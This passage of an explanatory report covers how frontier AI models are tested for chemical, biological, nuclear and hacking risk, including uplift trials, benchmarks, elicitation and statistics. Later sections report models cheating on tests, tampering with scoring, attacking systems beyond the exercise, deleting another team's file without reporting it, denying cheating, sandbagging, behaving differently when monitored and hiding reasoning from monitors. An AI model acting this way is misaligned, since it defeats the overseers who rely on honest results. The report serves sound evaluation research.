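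Ethical concerns also limit the size of a trial. Every participant in OpenAI's study learned something about biological threats, so OpenAI kept the number of participants low. It checked them for criminal records, made them sign confidentiality agreements and based each task on a different organism, so that the answers did not combine into a full set of instructions. Active Site avoided much of the problem by using harmless materials and unconnected tasks. These choices also made the trial less realistic, since nobody had to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or carry one project from start to finish.

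### Trials and release decisions

Trials are useful because they measure what evaluators would otherwise have to guess. In 2025 models were beating virologists on written tests, and most experts expected that to carry over to the laboratory. After Active Site's result, several of them lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also settled part of an old argument by showing how far novices get without AI. They did much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected, and much worse at cloning and producing a virus.

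The main argument against relying on uplift trials is that they take too long. METR points out that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a good trial takes many weeks to run and longer to prepare. Each trial also covers only one kind of attacker. Active Site's result is little help in judging whether AI could help a team of experts design something new, and trials with experts are harder because there are fewer experts to recruit and no agreed measure of success. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven developers and listed an uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

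In 2026, evaluators treat trials as one source of evidence among several. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined small trials with automated benchmarks and interviews in which more than a dozen experts probed the model. In one trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 mistakes, each of which would ruin the work. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at an average below 1.8.

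Nobody wrote a complete protocol, but with 12 people the true success rate could be as high as 22%. The control group had only six members. In a second trial, which Anthropic also called an uplift trial, all ten participants had the model, so experts had to judge how much it had helped.

The trials took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, then used the benchmarks to argue that the earlier version was about as capable as the released one. This is a sensible use of a quick test, but it works only if the benchmarks measure the abilities that mattered in the trials.

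METR's researcher proposes routinely combining trials with benchmarks. Independent teams would run a large trial about every six months, perhaps with money pooled by the developers, to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Between trials, developers would test each new model on the benchmarks alone. If a model had given novices little help in the laboratory, a new model with a similar benchmark score would be less worrying. A much higher score would be harder to interpret, because a single trial cannot show the score at which a model's help begins to matter.

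Under this plan, a dangerous model might be on sale for months before a trial showed it was dangerous. METR's researcher thinks that may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards. The researcher also wants developers to have stronger safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. The plan does not work for models whose weights are public, because a developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

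## Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Developers' reports on CBRN weapons are often mostly about biology. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists five biology tests and one chemistry test under that heading, but none for radiological or nuclear weapons. xAI concentrates on biology because it thinks biological weapons could probably do the most harm. There are also practical reasons why the other three threats have fewer public tests.

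### Why there are so few

Secrecy is a major obstacle to testing AI models on nuclear weapons. OpenAI tested its o1 model on radiological and nuclear weapons without using classified information. It concluded that the model, with its safeguards on, could not meaningfully help develop such weapons, but warned that it could not assess some steps and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy.

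Specialists are also hard to find. SecureBio recruited many of its virologists at a conference, but most people who know in detail how nuclear weapons work have government jobs and are not allowed to discuss it.

Nuclear weapons also require materials that governments guard closely. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. This limits how much a model's advice could add. If a group already had a 50% chance of learning what it needs, perfect technical advice would at most double its overall chance of success. That chance would still be small unless the advice also helped the group get the material.

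Evaluators disagree about where else this reasoning applies. Apertus is a family of medium-sized models with public weights. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers considered an attacker working at home and left out nuclear and biological weapons because of the components and equipment they require. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, by contrast, treat biological knowledge as a serious danger. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for testing biological knowledge even if equipment is the obstacle, because equipment may become easier to get and some knowledge helps people get it.

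### The chemistry part of WMDP

Several developers test chemistry with WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version that Li and colleagues describe had 412 four-option questions, and developers now use 408. The questions cover the stages of a chemical or explosive attack, but the largest group, 130 questions, tests general knowledge. Only 41 concern obtaining materials. Despite its name, WMDP has no radiological or nuclear part.

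Because the questions are public, Li and colleagues chose knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need but less dangerous. This choice makes the test safer to publish but less relevant to real weapons. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and two more judged whether it was too sensitive. To see how much the choice affected scores in biology, Li and colleagues kept 122 sensitive questions private. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions. Li and colleagues describe no similar check for chemistry.

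| Test-taker | WMDP-Chem score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Human experts | 43.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023 | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 | 59.7% |
| Beam | 62.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 77% |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 90% |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the source of the expert baseline, and it reports that all the frontier models it covers scored well above that baseline. It concludes that dangerous chemical knowledge could be readily accessible through current models, which would lower the barriers for attackers. The scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because even Zephyr-7B matched the experts.

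Li and colleagues built WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to help researchers remove it. They caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Only a low score would be reassuring, and leading models no longer score low.

The scores are also hard to compare. The *Beam Model Technical Report* supplies the figures for Beam, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Its method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model cannot reason first. xAI does not describe its method, and Grok's 12-point lead over GLM-5.3 may partly reflect a difference in method. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 is only about five questions. Contamination could also explain high scores, since the questions have been public since 2024.

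### Testing whether chemistry models can be misused

Other chemistry tests examine how a model responds to dangerous requests. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions about the properties of chemicals, whether particular uses of them are legal, and how to make them. A program grades the answers for accuracy and safety. The benchmark has over 30,000 samples, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025).

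*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for chemical research in a simulated workflow with tools for searching the literature and predicting a substance's properties. In most of the 432 cases, a second model tries to steer the agent towards a hazardous substance over several steps. An attack counts as successful only if the agent's final answer contains a complete procedure. This happened in 25.6% of runs across four models. The defenses the researchers tried lowered the rate only to between 9.2% and 22.5%.

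Yao and colleagues did not check whether any of the procedures would work, so the 25.6% may include convincing procedures that would fail. A model that knows little chemistry could also look safe because it cannot finish the task. The public version gives only broad hazard classes and leaves out the target substances and the wording of the attacks, which is a sensible precaution but prevents outsiders from checking the grading.

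### What developers report about chemistry

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a test Amazon added that uses pictures of chemical structures. The model must recognize the substance, judge how hazardous it is, and then answer or refuse. Written questions don't test whether a model can recognize a substance from a picture. But a model might fail because it misread the picture or misjudged the danger, and a single score would not show which.

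Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, assesses chemical and biological risk together, but all the automated tests are biological. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on experts who developed attack scenarios with the model, generally using a version without safeguards, and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.

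The experts may have disagreed because they chose different scenarios or because some were better at prompting. Giving them all the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Anthropic nevertheless reached the same verdict for chemical and biological weapons. As a precaution, it treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons of either kind.

OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra a single rating of High for biological and chemical risk, Notebookcheck reported. A joint rating is cautious as long as models are more dangerous in biology than in chemistry. If a model were stronger in chemistry, tests that mostly cover biology could miss the danger.

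The European consortium may eventually fill part of this gap. It plans to cover all four CBRN threats, but *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces the work and gives no chemical results. Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor, is the only one of the six organizations whose stated role specifically includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

### How the American government tested Claude

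In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons, began testing whether people could misuse Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to develop weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

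After a year of such tests, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign. NNSA wrote a list, which it could share outside government, of warning signs that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used NNSA's example prompts to generate hundreds of test prompts. NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these prompts, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. Because the test prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to give the government its users' conversations, and NNSA did not reveal its secrets.

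The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Its only errors were the harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. This means about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the reported test used about 300, only around 80 were benign. With no false alarms among 80 benign prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%, at 95% confidence.

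In ordinary use, harmful conversations are much rarer, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the benign ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

When Anthropic used the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, the classifier flagged harmless conversations about current events during a period of news about the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Both results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no accuracy figure for real traffic.

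Outsiders could not check the list of warning signs, the prompts or NNSA's judgments. The test prompts and the classifier both drew on NNSA's guidance, so the test may have left out approaches that NNSA had overlooked. Most importantly, the 96% measures how well the classifier labels conversations, not Claude's ability to help with a weapon. Assessing that ability was the original purpose of the tests, but Anthropic's account of the partnership does not include what NNSA found.

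NNSA was a potential user of Claude, so it was not a disinterested tester either. Its partnership with Anthropic also looked for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) pointed out that this might affect the nuclear work. A developer that relies on one government for nuclear tests can lose its evaluator for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests.

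### Nuclear tests without classified weapons data

The Frontier Model Forum suggests focusing on events that come before anyone builds a weapon. It held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where experts named theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities as the most serious outcomes. Evaluators could study these without knowing how to design a bomb. Some existing cybersecurity tests are relevant, such as AISI's Cooling Tower range, which includes industrial control systems.

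This approach solves only part of the problem of classified information. The Forum claims that it avoids the problem, but also acknowledges that details of how facilities protect themselves are often sensitive or classified. The Forum has proposed developing shared tests that don't need such information.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presents political scenarios, such as a country under pressure from its rivals, and asks whether the country should build a nuclear weapon. The answers may matter to governments that use AI for advice, but they do not show whether a model could help someone obtain or build a weapon.

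### Radiological tests

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Almost no public tests measure whether AI models could help someone make one. Radiological hazards are one of eight classes in the benchmark by Yao and colleagues and account for 54 of its 432 cases. Kumar and colleagues (2025), at the security company Enkrypt AI, tested ten models on 200 prompts about CBRN weapons, but they measured whether safeguards held, not how much the models' answers would help.

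Developers have done some private testing. Google has an internal set of multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the Gemma 3 models' knowledge in these areas as low but gives no scores. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists a developer that had specialists carry out open-ended radiological and nuclear assessments. These descriptions are too brief to show how hard the questions were or what result would have caused concern.

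Radiological weapons do not require the secrets of bomb design, so outsiders should find them easier to study than nuclear weapons. The shortage of tests may reflect a belief that radiological weapons would kill fewer people than a pandemic or a nuclear explosion, rather than secrecy. That would be a reasonable basis for giving these tests lower priority, but not for assuming that models are safe in this area.

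### What a government can share

When only a government has the necessary knowledge, it can write questions for the developer, run the test itself or report only a verdict.

| Government's role | What the developer gets | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the questions | A test it can repeat on every new model | Scores, a description of the method and perhaps some sample questions | Officials must remove secret content, and the developer could train on the questions |
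| Runs the test | Detailed findings, if its staff have the right clearances | Usually a summary | Each new model requires secure access and scarce government specialists |
| Reports only a verdict | A warning to add safeguards, but little help in choosing them | A yes or no that people must take on trust | Nobody outside can find mistakes |

NNSA combined the first two approaches. It tested Claude in secret, then gave Anthropic a list that the company could use every day without access to classified information. The public received one accuracy figure but no verdict on the model.

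Publicly announcing that a model failed would tell attackers which one to use. The government could wait to announce a failure until the developer had fixed the problem. But if it published only favorable verdicts, people might take its silence about a model to mean that the model had failed.

For nuclear weapons, the government should run the most important tests, since only it can include the classified steps. It could still publish the model version, whether safeguards were on, the number of tasks, the comparison group and the threshold it set in advance. These details would reveal little about weapons but would let readers judge how much weight to give the verdict.

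Li and colleagues kept a private set of biology questions, and a government could adapt this approach as a further check. It could give developers an unclassified set of questions, keep a classified set, and publish how closely models' scores on the two sets agree. If the scores agreed across many models, developers could rely on the unclassified set between government tests. A second government with its own weapons specialists, such as Britain's, could then repeat the classified test to look for mistakes, since outside scientists would not be allowed to check it.

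## Finding out what the model can do at its best

A test score records what a model did with the tools, instructions and computing power that the evaluator gave it. Elicitation means improving those conditions until the model shows its full ability. If evaluators do this badly, the model may fail tasks it could have done, and the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

An outside evaluator may have three weeks with a model, while criminals can experiment for as long as it is on sale, copy each other's methods and adopt better tools as they appear. A score from a weak effort is therefore only a minimum estimate of what the model can do, so it can show that the model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Testing a version without safeguards stops refusals from lowering the score, but the model can still fail for many other reasons.

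### From tools to fine-tuning

The simplest improvement is to give the model tools. A model that can run code can test its own work, and one that can search the internet doesn't have to rely on memory. According to techUK, a British technology trade association, AISI's first trends report found that agents with search or code execution were increasingly useful for parts of biological design. An evaluator who tested the same models in a plain chat window would miss this. Evaluators should provide the tools that the attacker in the threat model could get.

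The next thing to improve is the software around the model, often called a scaffold. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and manages what information the model receives at each step. METR tests scaffolds on a small development set of tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It picks a suitable one and fixes failures that the model did not cause. It then runs a separate, larger set of tasks for the official result. The separation matters because tuning a scaffold to particular tasks can raise the score on them without revealing any more general ability.

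Prompts can greatly affect test results. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, a single instruction not to use the internet almost eliminated the forbidden attacks. That experiment measured behavior rather than ability, but a vague task description could plausibly lower a model's score on a skill test by many points.

Evaluators can also let the model try more than once. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average of around 50%. If METR had counted a task as solved whenever at least one run succeeded, the score would have been about 67%. The higher figure is a better estimate of what the model could do for an attacker who can retry unnoticed and can tell when an attempt has worked.

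More computing per task lets a model reason for longer and correct more of its mistakes. METR sets a token limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. A tight limit, like AISI's on its short hacking tasks, makes sense for comparing models over time, but evaluators should not use the resulting score to estimate what an attacker could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the Zero Energy range cost about $50, and most criminal groups could pay for many such runs.

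Fine-tuning usually takes the most work, and evaluators need the developer's permission to do it on a closed model. For a model with public weights, skipping fine-tuning is hard to defend, since anyone can download the model and fine-tune it. For this reason, OpenAI did its own worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. For a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune, the method mostly shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, though it can also reveal abilities the model is hiding.

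### When to stop trying

An evaluator can always try one more prompt, so it helps to decide on a stopping rule before testing begins. If the score crosses the threshold for stronger safeguards, the evaluator can stop immediately, because more effort would not change the decision. If the score stays below the threshold, the evaluator should continue until all of the following are true:

- several serious changes have together failed to raise the score on the development set by more than chance would explain;
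- someone has read the remaining failures and found that they come from the model's own mistakes, not from broken software, refusals or an exhausted budget;
- the model has had at least as much computing per task as the attacker in the threat model could afford.

Small changes can together raise a model's score substantially, even when the gain from each is too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 development tasks and the threshold is 50%. The margin of error on that score is about nine percentage points either way, so a three-point gain from one change would look like noise, but five such gains would bring the model to the threshold. The evaluator should therefore compare the latest score with the one from several changes earlier, not just with the previous one.

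Evaluators often reach the deadline before they have found the best a model can do. They should then report how much effort went into the test and whether the score was still rising. Readers who know that a model reached 45% after eight days, and gained ten points in the last three days, will rightly treat it as close to the threshold.

### Sandbagging

All these methods rely on the model trying to do well. If it is sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately performs worse than it can, better tools and longer runs may make little difference.

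Some signs of sandbagging are statistical. A model guessing at random on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options will get about 25 right. It would score 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests, so a score that low suggests that the model knew many of the answers and avoided them, unless the marking was faulty. A score of 25 doesn't show whether the model was sandbagging. Another sign is a large jump in score after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, which are too few to teach a difficult skill and probably brought out one the model already had. Evaluators can also look for models that fail easy tasks but pass harder ones of the same kind.

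The most direct evidence on whether a model is deliberately underperforming comes from its written reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review found many cases of cheating, which is some evidence that the reasoning was informative. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. But the reliability of such a checklist depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge of its own model.

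### When the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Signs of a test environment include invented company names, tidy instructions and networks with no other activity. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than in ordinary use, or may treat its actions as having no real consequences.

Evaluators can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives a minimum rate of test awareness, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Evaluators can also change how realistic the test looks and see whether the model's behavior changes, as Anthropic did when it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real.

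Even experienced evaluators can disagree about what such experiments mean. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they realized they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Customers should also see the improvement if it came from training, but it may disappear in real work if it came from awareness of the test. AISI has since found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. That finding makes test awareness harder to dismiss as the explanation, but doesn't settle the matter.

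A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous habit that would appear in 5% of ordinary runs. The evaluator runs 50 tests and sees nothing. If the model never recognizes a test, it would have only an 8% chance of passing all 50 with the habit, so the evaluator can lower the estimate from 20% to about 2%. If the model recognizes four tests out of five and behaves well in those, that chance rises to about 60%, and the estimate should fall only to 13%.

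A model's awareness that it is being tested makes tests of behavior less reliable than tests of ability. A model cannot take over a simulated network by pretending, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are good evidence of skill whether or not it knew it was in a test. Failures are weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have been sandbagging. In tests of behavior, a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it believes everything is simulated.

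### Cheating on the task

A model can also score too high by passing a test's checks without doing what the test was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model might find the answer online or tamper with the program that marks its work.

In July 2026 AISI published a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on capture-the-flag tasks. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of attempted cheating, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview the lowest, at 7.8%. The models searched for published solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and looked for leaked answers in the testing software. In one case, a setup mistake made the task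 impossible, and the model kept looking for a way through until it contacted an outside internet service and set off a security alert.

AISI cautioned that cheating doesn't show that a model intends to deceive the way a person might. It thinks cheating rates depend heavily on how a developer trains its models, not just on how capable the models are.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, found much larger differences between developers with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched publicly in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In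 one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

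The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. According to the report, open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

Each percentage is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which a model always cheated would add four points. One scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but not for the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates don't show how much cheating inflates a model's scores on dangerous-capability tests, where the tasks and the opportunities to cheat are different. They are more useful for deciding how carefully to check for cheating. If the rates carried over to a test of 200 runs, an evaluator would expect one or two suspicious runs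 from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 125 from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Finding and rescoring suspicious runs

METR looks for suspicious runs in its records using language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to rescore them before METR calculates the result. AISI also manually checks the results it publishes. In its study, AISI found that neither questioning a model nor reading its reasoning catches every case.

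An evaluator who finds a cheating run can count it as a failure, leave it out or run the task again. Counting it as a failure denies the model credit it didn't earn, but may understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving it out can distort the average if models cheat mostly on the hardest tasks. The best choice is usually to close the loophole and repeat the run. If there is no time, the evaluator can publish the score both ways. In AISI's study, the two scores for GPT-5.4 could have differed by up to 14 percentage points if every attempt at cheating had succeeded.

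A run in which the model cheats can be evidence of a dangerous skill. For example, a model that breaks into the marking software has failed the exercise but shown that it can hack software. Rescoring the run as a plain failure would hide this, so evaluators should record the cheating separately.

Evaluators can also design tests that make cheating easier to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni's remedy is to build known loopholes into the tasks of Terminal-Bench, a widely used coding benchmark, so that a program can detect automatically when a model uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often models use the planted loopholes. Models may still find other loopholes, and a model that recognizes a planted one as a trap may avoid it.

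### Less visible reasoning

Evaluators read a model's written reasoning to tell whether it refused a task or couldn't do it, to look for sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and to find out how it reached a suspiciously good answer. This gets harder when a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

AISI has measured the change with mathematics problems that models had to solve without showing any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. Recent models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

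AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

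METR's conclusion about GPT-5 relied partly on reading its reasoning. The same review of a newer model would be less reassuring, because the model could do more of the relevant thinking without writing it down. Evaluators will have to rely more on methods that do not depend on the written reasoning, such as fine-tuning the model, varying how realistic a test is and examining activations. Most of these methods require deeper access than developers usually give.

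### Why METR finds current models harder to measure

Even an honest model that tries its best can be too capable for the available tests. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing it. To estimate it, METR times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

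To locate that point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the specific number literally. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

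The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but each one needs a human completion time for comparison. To measure these times, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). Having three people attempt each of the 31 tasks would take 744 hours, more than four months of full-time work for one person, even if every task took only eight hours and nobody failed.

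METR leaves out failed attempts when it averages how long people take on a task, which makes the task look shorter than it is for a typical professional. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that taking failures into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR sees a bias in the other direction, since the people it hires don't know the project and probably take longer than an expert would in their normal job. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures, because the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

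Difficulty for models also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

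In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks, some far longer than the old ones and some more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued for a year, METR would need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, to find the point where models fail half the time. It would have to start timing people on those tasks long before the models existed.

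Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, so comparing models with people no longer shows how much the models could still improve. They were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks can still separate models from experts, but no program can mark a newly designed evaluation, so METR's researchers have to read each one.

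## Reading the score

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved 24 of 40 hacking tasks, or 60%. Even if the tasks measure the right ability, that figure depends on luck, how many attempts the model had, whether the model had seen the answers before, and whether the marking was correct.

### Sampling error

The 40 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks the evaluator could have written, and another 40 would probably have given a different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, it is:

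√(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks) = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.077

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 percentage points, on either side of the score, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were 70%, this test could not show whether the model had reached it.

Suppose a second model solves 28 of 40 tasks, or 70%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 10.6 points. The second model leads by 10 points, but the interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +31, so the first model may be better. With the same scores, each model would need about 173 tasks before the interval excluded zero.

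*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired comparison when both models take the same test. Both models tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and comparing them task by task removes that shared variation. For example, if two models score 60 and 70 on the same 100 tasks, an unpaired comparison gives an interval of about −3 to +23 points for the difference. If the stronger model solved 14 tasks that the weaker one failed, and the weaker one solved 4 that the stronger one failed, the paired interval is about 2 to 18 points, which is good evidence of a real difference. On a test of 40 tasks, though, even a paired comparison can't give good evidence of a 10-point difference. If the stronger model solved all 24 of the weaker model's tasks and four more, a split that one-sided would still occur one time in eight between equally capable models, the same chance as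 four coin tosses all landing the same way.

Related tasks widen the interval because they provide less independent information. Suppose the 40 tasks came from ten simulated networks, with four tasks on each, and the model solved every task on six networks and none on the other four. The evaluator then effectively has ten independent results instead of 40, and the interval grows to roughly 30% to 90%. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

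Running each task several times narrows the confidence interval around a score, but only up to a point. In an example where task difficulty is evenly spread, Miller's formula implies that even unlimited attempts would narrow the interval by about 42%. To narrow it further, the evaluator needs new tasks.

A narrower interval is correct if the reader cares only about the tasks in the test. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a statistical guide for evaluators, calls performance on those tasks benchmark accuracy and performance on all similar questions generalized accuracy. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually more relevant to safety, because attackers choose their own targets.

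### When a model never succeeds

If a model fails all 50 of its attempts, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests that success is impossible. A better method is to find the highest true success rate at which 50 failures in a row would still be plausible. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 50 independent failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. The evaluator can therefore rule out rates above roughly 6%, but not lower ones.

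If every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. An evaluator therefore needs about 300 straight failures to show that the rate is below 1%. Even a low rate matters because an attacker can keep trying. After 50 straight failures, the exact upper bound is 5.8%. If that were the true rate, another 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

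The same reasoning applies to perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on the Zero Energy range are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. These limits assume that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of five tasks do not count as 50 independent attempts. Runs are also not independent if one agent leaves behind something that helps the next, as happened in AISI's tests.

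### One success or success every time

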